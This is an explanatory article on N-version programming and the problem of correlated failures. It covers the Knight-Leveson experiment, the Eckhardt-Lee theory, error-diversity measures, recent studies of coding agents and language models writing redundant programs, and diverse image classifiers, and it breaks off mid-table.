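# Automatically generating diverse AI models that fail independently

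## Redundant versions and the arithmetic of shared errors

An N-version system runs several separately made versions of one component on the same input and decides the output by a vote or a comparison. If one version makes a mistake that the others avoid, the vote hides it. Engineers first used the idea in computer hardware and then in software, and researchers now try it with neural networks and language models. How much this helps depends on how often the versions fail on the same inputs. Three versions that usually fail together require three times the resources of one and are hardly more reliable. A search program that replaces human designers therefore needs to generate versions that are accurate and that make their errors on different inputs.

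### From spare circuits to separate programs

A computer with triple-modular redundancy has three copies of each module and passes on the output that at least two of them agree on. Lyons and Vanderkulk's *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (1962) estimated the reliability of such a machine by calculation and by simulating component failures on an IBM 704. Triplication helps against physical breakdown because when a part burns out in one copy, the same part in the other two remains intact.

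Software does not wear out. A program fails because somebody made a mistake in specifying or writing it, and, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity*, a program that has failed on some input will normally fail on it again until somebody corrects the mistake. Copying the program copies the mistake. Avizienis, in *Dependable Computing Depends on Structured Fault Tolerance*, gives this as the reason why each version needs a separate design. Three copies of a program return the same wrong answer three times, and the vote is unanimous. Three copies of a trained AI model do likewise, since they hold the same numbers and carry out the same calculation. (A language model that picks its words partly at random can vary from run to run, but every run uses the same weights.)

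Copies help a little when they do not receive exactly the same input. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which survived 82% of software-caused failures by running two copies of their software on loosely linked machines. Many of those failures needed a particular internal state, which rarely occurred on both machines at once. When the input alone triggers a mistake, every copy that receives that input makes the same mistake.

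Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming in the late 1970s, from research that began at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1975. Separate teams write the program from a common specification without talking to one another. A supervising program then runs every version on the same inputs and compares the results at agreed points. If two versions disagree, the comparison doesn't show which one is wrong, so a two-version system has to shut down safely or use some other recovery procedure. With three versions, a majority can overrule a single faulty one. Project managers may let the teams choose their own tools, or they may use forced diversity, which means prescribing different programming languages and test methods so that the teams find different inputs hard.

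Airbus used diverse software in the flight controls of the A320, A330 and A340, and several railways used it in signalling. Avizienis lists the Boeing 777 among systems with diverse hardware and software, but Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing kept diverse hardware and decided against diverse software. They say Boeing's reason was that separating the teams would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that catch errors in the requirements. Their account is later than Avizienis's and cites a Boeing source for this reasoning.

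N-version programming borrowed both the voter and a way of calculating the chance of joint failure from hardware. If two components fail independently, meaning that the failure of one doesn't change the probability that the other fails, the chance of both failing is the product of their failure rates. Two programs that are each wrong once in a thousand runs would then be wrong together once in a million. This assumption was optimistic even for hardware. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, repeats a calculation for a two-out-of-three system that must fail on fewer than one demand in a thousand. Each component could fail on 1.8% of demands if failures were independent, but on only 0.5% with a realistic allowance for common causes. In the best-known test of the assumption for programs, John Knight and Nancy Leveson rejected it in 1986 after testing 27 versions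 of one program.

### Learned models and automated search

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these weights until the network gives good outputs on a collection of examples. An image classifier is a network that labels pictures, and a language model is one that continues text. Nobody writes down the rule a classifier uses to tell a cat from a dog, so its mistakes come from the training examples, the design of the network and the course that training happened to take. Two networks that share any of these may make some of the same errors.

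An ensemble is a group of models whose outputs are combined by voting or averaging. Machine learning researchers adopted ensembles largely to improve accuracy. *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles and Their Relationship with the Ensemble Accuracy* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) describes the two classic ways of making the members differ. Bagging trains each member on a different subset of the data. Boosting trains members one after another and gives each new member more of the examples that earlier members got wrong. Neither method measures how much the members differ while it runs.

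Neural architecture search automates the design of a network, including how many layers it has, which operations they perform and how they connect. A search program proposes a design, trains it or estimates how well it would do after training, and uses the resulting score to choose what to try next. Most searches look for the single most accurate network, but the score can also reward a network for what it adds to a group of networks.

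Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, makes new ones by mutating one or recombining two, and selects which survive. The candidates can be network designs, sets of weights or whole models. Some variants reward a candidate for behaving differently from those already found, rather than for accuracy alone.

Automation can produce many more versions than people can. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) tabulates nine software experiments that produced between 2 and 27 versions each, because people had to write every one. A search program can train hundreds of small networks. Whether their errors differ more than those of human-written programs is a separate question, and defining "differ" takes some arithmetic.

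### What a vote gains

A failure rate of 10% means that the version gives a wrong output on 10% of the inputs it receives in use, counting each input as often as it occurs. The version may be entirely deterministic, because the randomness is in which input comes next.

Take three versions with failure rate p and independent failures. Exactly two of them are wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p), and all three with probability p³. A majority is therefore wrong with probability

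3p² − 2p³

which for p = 10% comes to 2.8%. Five such versions would bring it down to about 0.9%. At p = 50% voting gains nothing, and above that it makes matters worse, because the majority is then more likely to be wrong than any one member.

The formula counts an input as a failure if at least two versions are wrong on it, even if their wrong answers differ. Two different wrong answers would leave the voter without a majority, and the system could raise an alarm. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) still counts this case as a failure, on the conservative view that a critical system may have nothing to fall back on.

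Now drop independence. Give each version a record with a 1 for every input it gets wrong and a 0 for every input it gets right. The error correlation, ρ, is the ordinary correlation between two such records. For two versions with failure rates p₁ and p₂,

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the probability that both versions fail if their failures are independent, and the second is the covariance of the two records. With both failure rates at 10% and ρ = 0.3, the probability that both fail is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 3.7%, compared with 1% under independence. When the first version fails, the second also fails 37% of the time, instead of 10%.

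The same correlation multiplies joint failures by a larger factor when the versions are more reliable. If each version fails on one input in a thousand, independent versions would fail together on one input in a million. With ρ = 0.3, they fail together on about 300 in a million, nearly all of which come from the correlation term. If ρ stays the same, halving each version's failure rate only roughly halves the joint failures, whereas it would quarter them if the versions were independent.

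Ensembles that average their members' outputs obey a similar rule. Kuncheva and Whitaker quote a result by Kagan Tumer and Joydeep Ghosh about avoidable error, which is the error above the minimum any classifier could reach. If the members' errors have correlation δ, an ensemble of L members has (1 + δ(L − 1))/L times a single member's avoidable error. At δ = 0.3, five members reduce that error to 44%, and adding more can never reduce it below 30%. These numbers are only a guide, because the derivation treats a classifier's probabilities for different labels as independent, which cannot be exactly true since they must add up to one.

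### Why separate work still produces shared errors

It might seem that strict separation of the teams would bring ρ to zero. Eckhardt and Lee proved that in general it does not.

Their model has two random draws. The first represents commissioning a version, and picks a program from all those that programmers might write to a given specification. The second picks an input from the mix the system receives in use. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of possible programs that fail on x. Littlewood and colleagues call θ the difficulty function, since a high value means that most people who attempt the program get that input wrong.

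Fix an input x. Two teams working in isolation make two separate draws, so both versions fail on x with probability θ(x)². For that one input the failures are independent. In use, however, nobody fixes the input, and the probability of a joint failure is the average of θ² over all inputs:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Here E[θ] is the average failure rate of a single version, so E[θ]² is the rate at which two versions would fail together if their failures were independent. Var(θ) measures how much difficulty varies across inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, and even versions written by different authors who share no code and never communicate fail together more often than independence would predict.

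Suppose half the inputs are easy, and a version fails on them with probability θ = 0.01, while the other half are hard, with θ = 0.19. A single version fails on 10% of inputs. Two versions fail together with probability (0.01² + 0.19²)/2 = 1.81%, against 1% under independence. The joint rate is higher because, when the first version has failed, the odds are 19 to 1 that the input was hard, and the second version fails on 19% of hard inputs. A majority of three such versions is wrong on 4.7% of inputs, compared with 2.8% under independence. The error correlation in this example is only 0.09, which many people would consider negligible.

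Versions that rarely fail can still fail together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and colleagues construct a case with five possible inputs and four possible programs. No program fails on the most common input, which makes up 99% of use, while the other four inputs have difficulties between 0.1 and 0.7. A single version fails on 0.58% of inputs. Two versions fail together on 0.37%, more than a hundred times the 0.0034% that independence would give, so adding the second version removes only about a third of the failures.

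Eckhardt and Lee assumed a plausible-looking spread of difficulty in which about 99% of inputs defeat no program and the hardest defeat a tenth of the programs. Pushing the probability of system failure below one in a billion then took seventeen versions, whereas the independence formula gives five. Inputs that defeat more than half the programs are worse, because the majority is usually wrong on them and adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely. In one of their cases, reliability peaked at seven versions and then declined. They had no data on real distributions and chose these for illustration, so the results show what is possible but do not estimate what is typical.

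Some inputs can expose more failures than others without being harder in any way a programmer would notice. Bishop found a purely mechanical cause of this in the Project on Diverse Software, in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a version of the same reactor protection program. One output was a single bit that had to be true if any of several conditions was true. A version that computed one condition wrongly still gave the right output whenever some other condition was true, so the mistake became visible only when all the others were false. This happened on the same inputs for every version, whatever its mistake. If those inputs make up one in ten, two unrelated mistakes will coincide at the output ten times as often as independence predicts.

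The model applies to neural networks with little change. The population of programmers becomes all the networks that one training recipe could produce from different random starting weights, and θ(x) becomes the proportion of them that misclassify x. Blurred pictures and ambiguous questions will have a high θ. Training another network by the same recipe is another draw from this population, and on average the probability that both networks fail on the same input will exceed the rate for independent failures by Var(θ). Two language models derived from the same trained model can be expected to share more errors, because they are not separate draws.

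The theorem applies only to averages over the population of versions. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two particular versions may have no failing inputs in common, so a designer with many versions can look for such a pair.

### Methods that find different inputs hard

A second way out is to change the population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions made by different methods. Method A has its own difficulty function θ_A and method B has θ_B. On a given input a version from each fails with probability θ_A(x)θ_B(x), and over all inputs

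P(both fail) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose method A, as in the earlier example, has θ = 0.01 on one half of the inputs and 0.19 on the other, and method B has the same two values the other way round. Each version still fails on 10% of inputs, but the two fail together on only 0.01 × 0.19 = 0.19% of them. That is less than a fifth of the rate under independence and about a tenth of the rate for two versions by method A. If B's hard inputs were unrelated to A's, the covariance would be zero and the joint rate would be 1%.

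The theoretical case for forced diversity does not require a negative covariance. Because (θ_A − θ_B)² cannot be negative, a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair. If the two methods have the same average failure rate and their failures are equally uneven, mixing them can only help. By the same logic, a system of five versions that fails only if all five fail should spread them as evenly as possible over the available methods.

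This result does not lead directly to a design rule, partly because methods are rarely equally good. Suppose method B fails on 50% of the inputs that A finds easy and on 20% of those that A finds hard. B is weakest where A is strongest, so the covariance is negative. Yet a mixed pair fails together on 2.15% of inputs, compared with 1.81% for two versions by method A, because B is too unreliable for its difference from A to compensate. For two-out-of-three majority voting, Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for the best allocation of methods. Littlewood and colleagues report that cases can be constructed in which three different methods do worse than three versions by a single method. This is possible because the failure rate of a majority vote depends on how often all three versions fail together as well as on how often each pair does.

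The largest obstacle was showing that the covariance is negative. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify that claim for a real project, because estimating θ_A and θ_B takes many programs by each method. Littlewood and Miller did find one negative value in data from an experiment in which the researchers planted errors in programs, but the case was contrived and required 13 programs by one method and 29 by the other. A more natural example, which nobody planned or could have counted on, comes from a single pair of faults in the reactor project. Bishop found faults in similar functions of two programs, where one program always output 1 when it failed and the other always output 0. Only one of these values can be wrong on a given input, so the two never failed together.

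The obstacle is much smaller for trained models. A researcher can train dozens of small networks with each of two recipes, run them all on a test set, and estimate both difficulty functions on each input. The estimates hold for inputs like those in the test set.

### How to measure shared errors

Two versions can be compared by running them on N inputs with known answers and counting how often both are right, only the first is right, only the second is right, and both are wrong. For the pair used above, with failure rates of 10% and ρ = 0.3, the expected counts for a thousand inputs are 837, 63, 63 and 37. Kuncheva and Whitaker compare ten statistics based on such records of right and wrong answers. Later work repeatedly uses three of them, along with a fourth statistic that also depends on what the wrong answers were.

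| Measure | Definition | Value for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Co-failure rate | share of all inputs on which both versions are wrong | 3.7% |
| Error correlation (ρ) | correlation between the two records of right and wrong answers | 0.3 |
| Disagreement | share of all inputs on which exactly one version is right | 12.6% |
| Same-error agreement | among inputs on which both are wrong, the share on which they give the same wrong answer | needs the answers; 81% if 30 of the 37 match |

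The co-failure rate, which Kuncheva and Whitaker call the double-fault measure, comes closest to what the builder of a redundant system wants to know. But a pair can have a low rate either because its errors fall on different inputs or merely because both versions are good. Dividing the rate by the product of the two versions' failure rates separates these causes. Bishop calls this ratio the dependency factor; it is 1 for independent versions and 3.7 for the pair in the table.

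Error correlation also corrects for accuracy, but its range depends on the failure rates. Two versions that each fail on 10% of inputs cannot have a correlation below −0.11, the value at which they never fail together. If one version fails on 10% of inputs and the other on 1%, their correlation cannot exceed 0.30, even when every failure of the better version is also a failure of the worse one. Comparing correlations between pairs of very different accuracy can therefore mislead.

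Disagreement is the easiest of these measures to misread. It equals the sum of the two failure rates minus twice the co-failure rate, so it rises when shared errors fall, but also when one version gets worse. Kuncheva and Whitaker give an extreme example for a related statistic. Two of three classifiers are always right and the third is always wrong, so the majority is always right. Replacing one of the good classifiers with a second that is always wrong makes the majority always wrong, yet the statistic stays at its maximum and the average disagreement between pairs is also unchanged. An automated search that rewards disagreement without also checking accuracy could make that replacement without lowering its score. After their experiments, Kuncheva and Whitaker doubted that diversity measures are of much use in building real ensembles.

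Some researchers instead measure disagreement as the share of inputs on which two versions give different answers. This measure includes inputs on which both versions are wrong in different ways, and it can be computed without knowing the right answers.

When two versions both fail, comparing their outputs reveals the failure only if their wrong answers differ. If the answers match, the system accepts the error as if it had been confirmed. The rate at which wrong answers match, called same-error agreement, has to be judged against the rate expected by chance. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match. On a question with four options, two versions that choose among the three wrong ones at random match a third of the time, and only agreement above that level points to a shared cause.

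## Programs written by students and by coding agents

Eckhardt and Lee's theorem gives a reason to expect separately written programs to fail together, but no figure for any real set of programs. An experiment published in 1986 provided one, and in 2026 a team from Stockholm and Montreal repeated that experiment with AI systems as the programmers.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students write 27 Pascal versions of one program from the same specification, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The program, called the Launch Interceptor Program, came from an aerospace company. It takes up to 100 radar echoes and determines whether to fire an anti-missile interceptor. It checks fifteen conditions, most of them geometric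 (one is whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius), and combines the results by rules given in the input. The output is 241 true-or-false values, one of which is the launch decision. A version failed on an input if any of the 241 values was wrong or if it crashed.

Knight and Leveson took a specification that had been used in an earlier experiment at another institute and rewrote it to remove the ambiguities found there. Students could not discuss the work with each other. They sent questions by email, and if a question exposed a general flaw, everyone received the answer. They also had to use a supplied function to compare all real numbers. It used only the first six significant digits, so that harmless rounding differences would not count as failures. Each finished program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a single shared set might have filtered out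 common mistakes.

The researchers then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs and checked the results against a 28th program, which had already passed several million tests. Each input represented an unusual event on the radar. If one such event occurred every ten minutes, the million inputs would cover about twenty years of service.

The programs were individually reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. The average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a post on a software engineering blog. They actually failed together on 1,255, about a hundred standard deviations more than expected. On two inputs, eight programs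 failed at once.

Distance between the programmers did not visibly reduce shared failures. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on 936 inputs in total, so if the two had failed independently, they would have shared about 0.3 failures on average.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles where they should have compared the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when calculated to six digits. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and other programmers overlooked one of these two cases. This oversight made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

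*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) traced the shared failures back to the code and found that some came from apparently different errors, because certain special inputs cause trouble in several parts of the solution. The program's many OR operations add to the correlation because they hide mistakes on most inputs and expose them all on the same few, as seen in the reactor project. By Bishop's analysis, this could make joint failures in the Launch Interceptor Program ten or a hundred times as frequent as independence predicts, so the program may be close to a worst case. The tenfold excess of 1986 is good evidence against independence, but it does not reliably indicate how large the effect is in other programs.

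### The dispute over the method

Avizienis and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph criticized the experiment for several years. Knight and Leveson quoted their objections and answered them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics mainly complained that Knight and Leveson's experiment was a casual class exercise, not N-version programming, and that the rigorous process developed at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed the method's published definition, and that their programs were better than any for which UCLA had published failure rates. The average version in Kelly's own experiment failed on 27% of inputs, though Knight and Leveson conceded that those inputs might have been chosen to be difficult.

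Avizienis and Lyu also pointed to a UCLA flight-control study in which the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. That count doesn't show whether the programs failed independently, because a voter compares outputs and different faults can make the same output wrong. UCLA had not published a test of independence for those programs. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long, compared with six for the Launch Interceptor, which the critics took as a sign of a more serious project with more room for diversity. Knight and Leveson replied that the extra pages prescribed algorithms and intermediate values, so the teams had all written much the same design. The UCLA researchers had also concluded that part of their specification was too detailed.

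Joseph objected that Knight and Leveson, like Eckhardt and Lee, counted a vote as failed even when the wrong answers differed. Knight and Leveson replied that a system also fails if it gives no answer when it needs to. Their reply is fair for an interceptor but less so for a railway signal, which can turn red when the versions disagree.

Knight and Leveson had the stronger case on whether versions fail independently. A NASA-led group that included Kelly had 20 versions of another program written at four universities, using a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected independence. But the critics were right that the method matters. Bishop reports that in a later flight-control experiment by Lyu and a colleague, an average group of three versions failed about 13 times less often than a single version, compared with about four times less often for the NASA programs. He attributes the larger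 improvement mostly to better programs, which had fewer faults to share.

Voting also reduced failures in the 1986 experiment. Knight and Leveson give an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single versions and 0.00004 for majority votes of three, a seventeenfold improvement, but independent failures would have made the improvement far larger. When failures are rare, a vote of three fails about three times as often as an average pair fails together. The 127 coincidences expected under independence average 0.36 for each of the 351 possible pairs, so an average triple should have failed on about one input in a million, rather than the roughly 40 in a million observed.

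### Ambiguous specifications

Every version starts from the same specification, so an ambiguity in it can mislead every team. In the early experiments that Bishop reviewed, specification problems were the main cause of faults shared between versions, partly because these faults were more likely to survive testing. In a German reactor-protection experiment, the specification caused 12 of the 104 faults found, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Testing is a weak defence against such faults because the people who write the tests may misread the specification in the same way.

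Two teams may resolve an ambiguity in the requirements differently, so it does not necessarily make their programs fail together. In the Project on Diverse Software, all seven faults in the final programs came from omissions or ambiguities in the requirements. Five of these faults affected only one program, and the other two each affected two. Formal notations reduced such faults, and later projects also sent every correction to all the teams and checked that each team had acted on it.

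Knight and Leveson maintained that none of the common faults in their experiment came from ambiguity in the specification. They published the specification, which let someone else test this claim forty years later.

### The same specification given to coding agents

A coding agent is a language model combined with a harness, software that lets the model read and write files, run programs and correct its own work. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used 23 models in five harnesses: Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini, and OpenCode, which ran open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. Each model wrote the Launch Interceptor Program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 configurations. The agents received the 1986 specification word for word, with the same kind of worked examples and comparison function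 that the students had.

After 200 acceptance tests, 48 programs remained and 21 had been rejected. In twelve of the rejected cases, the agent had not delivered the required program. Another five programs crashed immediately, and only four gave a wrong answer. The researchers then ran the remaining 48 on a million random inputs and checked their outputs against a new reference program.

Twenty-seven of the agents' 48 programs never failed, and one failed on 10,469 inputs. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the 115 that independence predicts. The ratio among the students' programs was about ten. The worst program makes the agents' ratio look smaller, because it failed so often that about 85 of the 115 expected joint failures involve it. Among the thirteen Pascal programs, two or more failed together on 419 inputs, where independence predicts 2.7.

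In the results of Ron and colleagues, the Python programs alone had 419 joint failures, as did the Rust programs alone, and no group of three failed on more inputs than that. The published counts all fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 versions failed on the same 419 inputs and two others both failed on the remaining ten. Sixteen of the 18 failed on nothing else. They came from different vendors' agents and covered all three languages.

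### One mistake in geometry

Most of this cluster comes from two of the fifteen conditions, 9 and 14. Condition 9 is true if the input contains three points, a set distance apart in the sequence, that no circle of radius r can contain. To check three points, a program should find the smallest circle that encloses them and compare its radius with r. Many of the agents' programs instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three points.

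If no angle of a triangle is larger than 90 degrees, its circumcircle is also its smallest enclosing circle. If one angle is larger than 90 degrees, the smallest enclosing circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the circumcircle is bigger. For example, a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. With r = 6, a program that uses the circumcircle wrongly reports that the points do not fit in a circle of radius r.

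This mistake is common in the code but rarely affects the output. Condition 9 is true if any eligible set of three points fails to fit, so wrongly deciding that a set fails to fit changes the result only when every eligible set fits. The acceptance test was unlikely to catch the mistake, because a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million passes 200 random tests 92% of the time.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. This is hard to accept for the circle mistake, because the specification requires that the points cannot be "contained within or on a circle" of the given radius, and nothing in that wording suggests a circumcircle. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the inputs that trigger the mistake are difficult ones, and the mistake supports Knight and Leveson's view that common faults come from misunderstood geometry.

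The researchers found one real ambiguity in the specification. According to its glossary, programmers may measure an angle clockwise or anticlockwise because the conditions come out the same either way, but the results can differ when numbers are compared to six significant digits. For example, an angle of 0.141591 is below a threshold of π − 3, or 0.141593. Measured the other way round, the angle is 6.141594 and the threshold is 6.141593. Both round to 6.14159, so the supplied function treats them as equal. Programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro failed for this reason. Correcting the glossary would remove these failures, whereas the circle mistake calls for better geometry or for tests that include flat triangles.

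### What voting gained

Ron and colleagues computed the majority vote for all 17,296 possible triples of the 48 programs. The average number of failures per million fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a triple. Of the triples, 68% never failed, compared with 56% of single versions. The worst triple failed on 419 inputs and the worst single version on 10,469. The researchers call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

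Independent failures would have given a much larger gain. The 115 expected coincidences, spread over 1,128 pairs, come to about 0.1 per pair. A triple contains three pairs, so an average triple would have failed on about 0.3 inputs in a million. The observed figure, 131, is more than 400 times that.

Most of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program. Of the average 387 failures per million, about 157 were on the 419 shared inputs and 230 were on other inputs. The worst program alone accounted for about 209 of those 230. Voting removed nearly all of the 230 but reduced the 157 only to 131, because 18 of the 48 programs fail on the shared inputs. At least two of these 18 programs appear in 31% of all triples, and in those triples the majority is wrong on all 419 inputs. Without the worst program, voting would have reduced the average only from 173 to about 123.

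Voting is still of some use as protection against picking a bad program. One of the 48 programs passed the acceptance test but fails on 1% of inputs, and a developer who picks at random has a one-in-48 chance of getting it. But 27 of the programs were flawless on the same million inputs, and a developer who could identify one of them would not need a vote. Comparing the programs' outputs before use would help to identify one. On ten thousand random inputs, the eighteen programs would almost certainly disagree with the other thirty at least once, and the developer could then work out which group was right. Bishop reports that this kind of comparison, called back-to-back testing, found 31 of 33 distinct faults in the reactor programs.

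The students' programs failed nearly twice as often on average as the agents' programs, but their triples failed less often, on about 40 inputs per million compared with 131 for the agents' triples. The exact ratio means little, because the two experiments drew their random inputs in different ways and the students' figure is rounded. The students' triples probably did better because the students' mistakes were more varied. By Bishop's count, no fault occurred in more than four of the 27 student programs, whereas one group of failures affected 18 of the agents' 48 programs.

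### Two hundred problems instead of one

The Launch Interceptor is a single specification whose logic encourages joint failures, and each configuration wrote only one program for it. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems. Each model made five attempts at each problem for every combination of five languages (Python, C++, Java, C and Rust) and three kinds of prompt, which gave 900 programs per problem. The models included GPT-4.1-mini, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, Claude 4.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-v3.2, but none of the largest frontier models. Each program was a single response to a prompt, and the models could not run and correct their code as an agent can.

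The researchers started from 1,651 problems and dropped those that nearly all or almost none of the programs solved. They also discarded the 41% of programs that failed three basic tests. They ran the remaining programs on ten ordinary tests per problem and about twenty edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum allowed size.

For each pair of programs, the researchers counted the tests that both failed and compared this with the number expected by chance. If two programs each fail 4 of 10 tests, the expected number of shared failures is 1.6, with a standard deviation of 0.8, so 4 shared failures would be 3 standard deviations above chance. The average pair was 2.04 standard deviations above chance on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, and about two thirds of pairs exceeded chance by a statistically significant margin.

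The rise on edge cases is smaller than it looks. This score equals the error correlation multiplied by the square root of the number of tests minus one, so it grows with the number of tests even if the correlation stays the same. The correlations themselves are very roughly 0.7 on ordinary tests and 0.8 on edge cases. The calculation also treats all tests as equally hard, so some of this correlation is only the variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described, though it still makes a voting system less effective.

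To express the cost of shared failures, Nogueira and colleagues defined redundancy effectiveness, the fraction of the improvement expected under independence that voting actually delivers. They call a program, or a group of programs that votes, correct on a problem only if it passes every test. For each group they compute

gain = (1 if the vote is correct, otherwise 0) − (fraction of members that are correct alone)

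headroom = (probability that the vote would be correct under independence) − (fraction of members that are correct alone)

and the redundancy effectiveness is the sum of the gains over many groups divided by the sum of the headrooms. Suppose three programs each fail 2 of 20 tests. None is correct alone. Under independence, a majority would pass any one test with probability 97.2% and all twenty with probability 57%, so the headroom is 0.57. If no two of the programs fail the same test, the vote is correct and the gain is 1. If any two share a failed test, the gain is 0. A single group can therefore land well above or below its expected value, which is why the researchers add up many groups before dividing.

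Voting had an effectiveness of 0.43 with three versions and 0.44 with five, less than half the benefit that independent failures would have given. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. The absolute reliability figures should be treated with some caution because, by the paper's counts, only about two thirds of the retained programs passed every test, and the paper does not explain how that fits with 0.88.

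### Which differences separated the failures

Nogueira and colleagues also compared groups whose members all shared some characteristic against groups in which at least two members differed on it.

| What varies | Three versions, same | Three versions, different | Five versions, same | Five versions, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
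| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Changing the prompt had almost no effect, even though one of the three prompts asked for an unconventional solution. Programs written from different prompts also looked nearly as similar as programs written from the same prompt.

Changing the programming language helped a little. Among the agents' programs that failed at all, 55% of the pairs in different languages had identical failure records, compared with 63% of the pairs in the same language. Changing the harness had a similar effect, with 55% for pairs with different harnesses and 65% for pairs with the same one. The language result agrees with the Launch Interceptor results of Ron and colleagues, and with the human experiments, from which Bishop concluded that the choice of language bore little relation to the number of common faults. A programmer who mistakenly believes that the circumcircle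 is the right circle will compute it in any language. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, these configurations were not different methods that had difficulty with different inputs.

Changing the model made the largest difference, and some pairs of models were much better than others. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least correlated failures of any pair, and groups of three programs drawn from these two models reached an effectiveness of 0.59. Weak models tended to fail together. Of the 254 programs that ran out of time on one problem, 209 came from four models, and none came from the strongest models.

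Programs that failed on different tests did not always have different faults. The researchers read about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, which involved checking how values were connected on a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most of them had the same flaw, which was that they relied on overall quantities such as the size of the grid and ignored how the values were arranged. A voter can still benefit when programs fail on different tests, but these differences may not persist on other inputs.

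Even with a choice of models to combine, voting did not beat the best single model. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. The least correlated pair did not beat GPT-OSS either. None of these models had been built or chosen to complement another.

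## Image classifiers made different by hand

An image classifier has no written specification for its makers to misread, and its mistakes come mainly from training. Machida (2019) applied N-version programming to trained models in *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems* and noted another difference, that a slight change in the input can change a model's answer. Developers can therefore vary more than teams and programming languages. They can change the training data, the learning algorithm, the network's architecture, the objective (the score that training is meant to improve) or the input that each version receives.

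The earlier experiments gave every program the same data, but image classifiers can also be given different inputs. Two cameras on a car photograph the same traffic light from different angles, and a model that misreads one picture may read the other correctly. If two models are each wrong on 20% of pictures and share half their errors, they are both wrong 10% of the time when given the same picture. If one of these models instead receives two pictures of each scene, and misreads the second 40% of the time after misreading the first, it is wrong on both 8% of the time. By Machida's derivation, two models given a different picture each are both wrong about 6% of the time, compared with 4% if they failed independently. These figures are optimistic because they count the system as successful whenever either answer is right.

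### Overlap between error sets

Suppose version A misreads 10 pictures out of 100, version B misreads 20, and 6 pictures are in both sets. Machida divides the shared errors by the smaller set, which gives an overlap of 6/10, or 0.6. This is the probability that B fails on a picture that A failed on. If the failures were independent, the expected number of shared errors would be two, for an overlap of 0.2. Some later work divides by the larger set instead, which gives this pair an overlap of 6/20, or 0.3.

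Two further measures describe the whole group. Coverage is the share of pictures that at least one version gets right, here 94%, and certainty is the share that all of them get right, here 76%. Adding another version can never lower coverage or raise certainty.

### Digits and traffic signs

Machida measured these quantities on two sets of pictures in a second paper from 2019, *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*. One was MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training and 10,000 test pictures. The other contained Belgian traffic signs of 62 types, with 4,591 training and about 2,500 test pictures.

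The first group of versions used three learning algorithms. One was a small convolutional network, which slides filters across the picture to detect local patterns. The second was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and the third was a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that separates the classes by the widest margin. The second group consisted of three neural networks: the same convolutional network, a "dense" one without filters, and an "expanded" one with an extra layer of them. Machida's published coverage and certainty figures yield these counts:

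| Versions and test pictures | Errors of each version | Errors shared by each pair | Errors shared by all three | Errors of the majority | Majority errors if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three algorithms, 10,000 digits | 109, 293, 296 | 82, 73, 170 | 66 | 193 | 15 |
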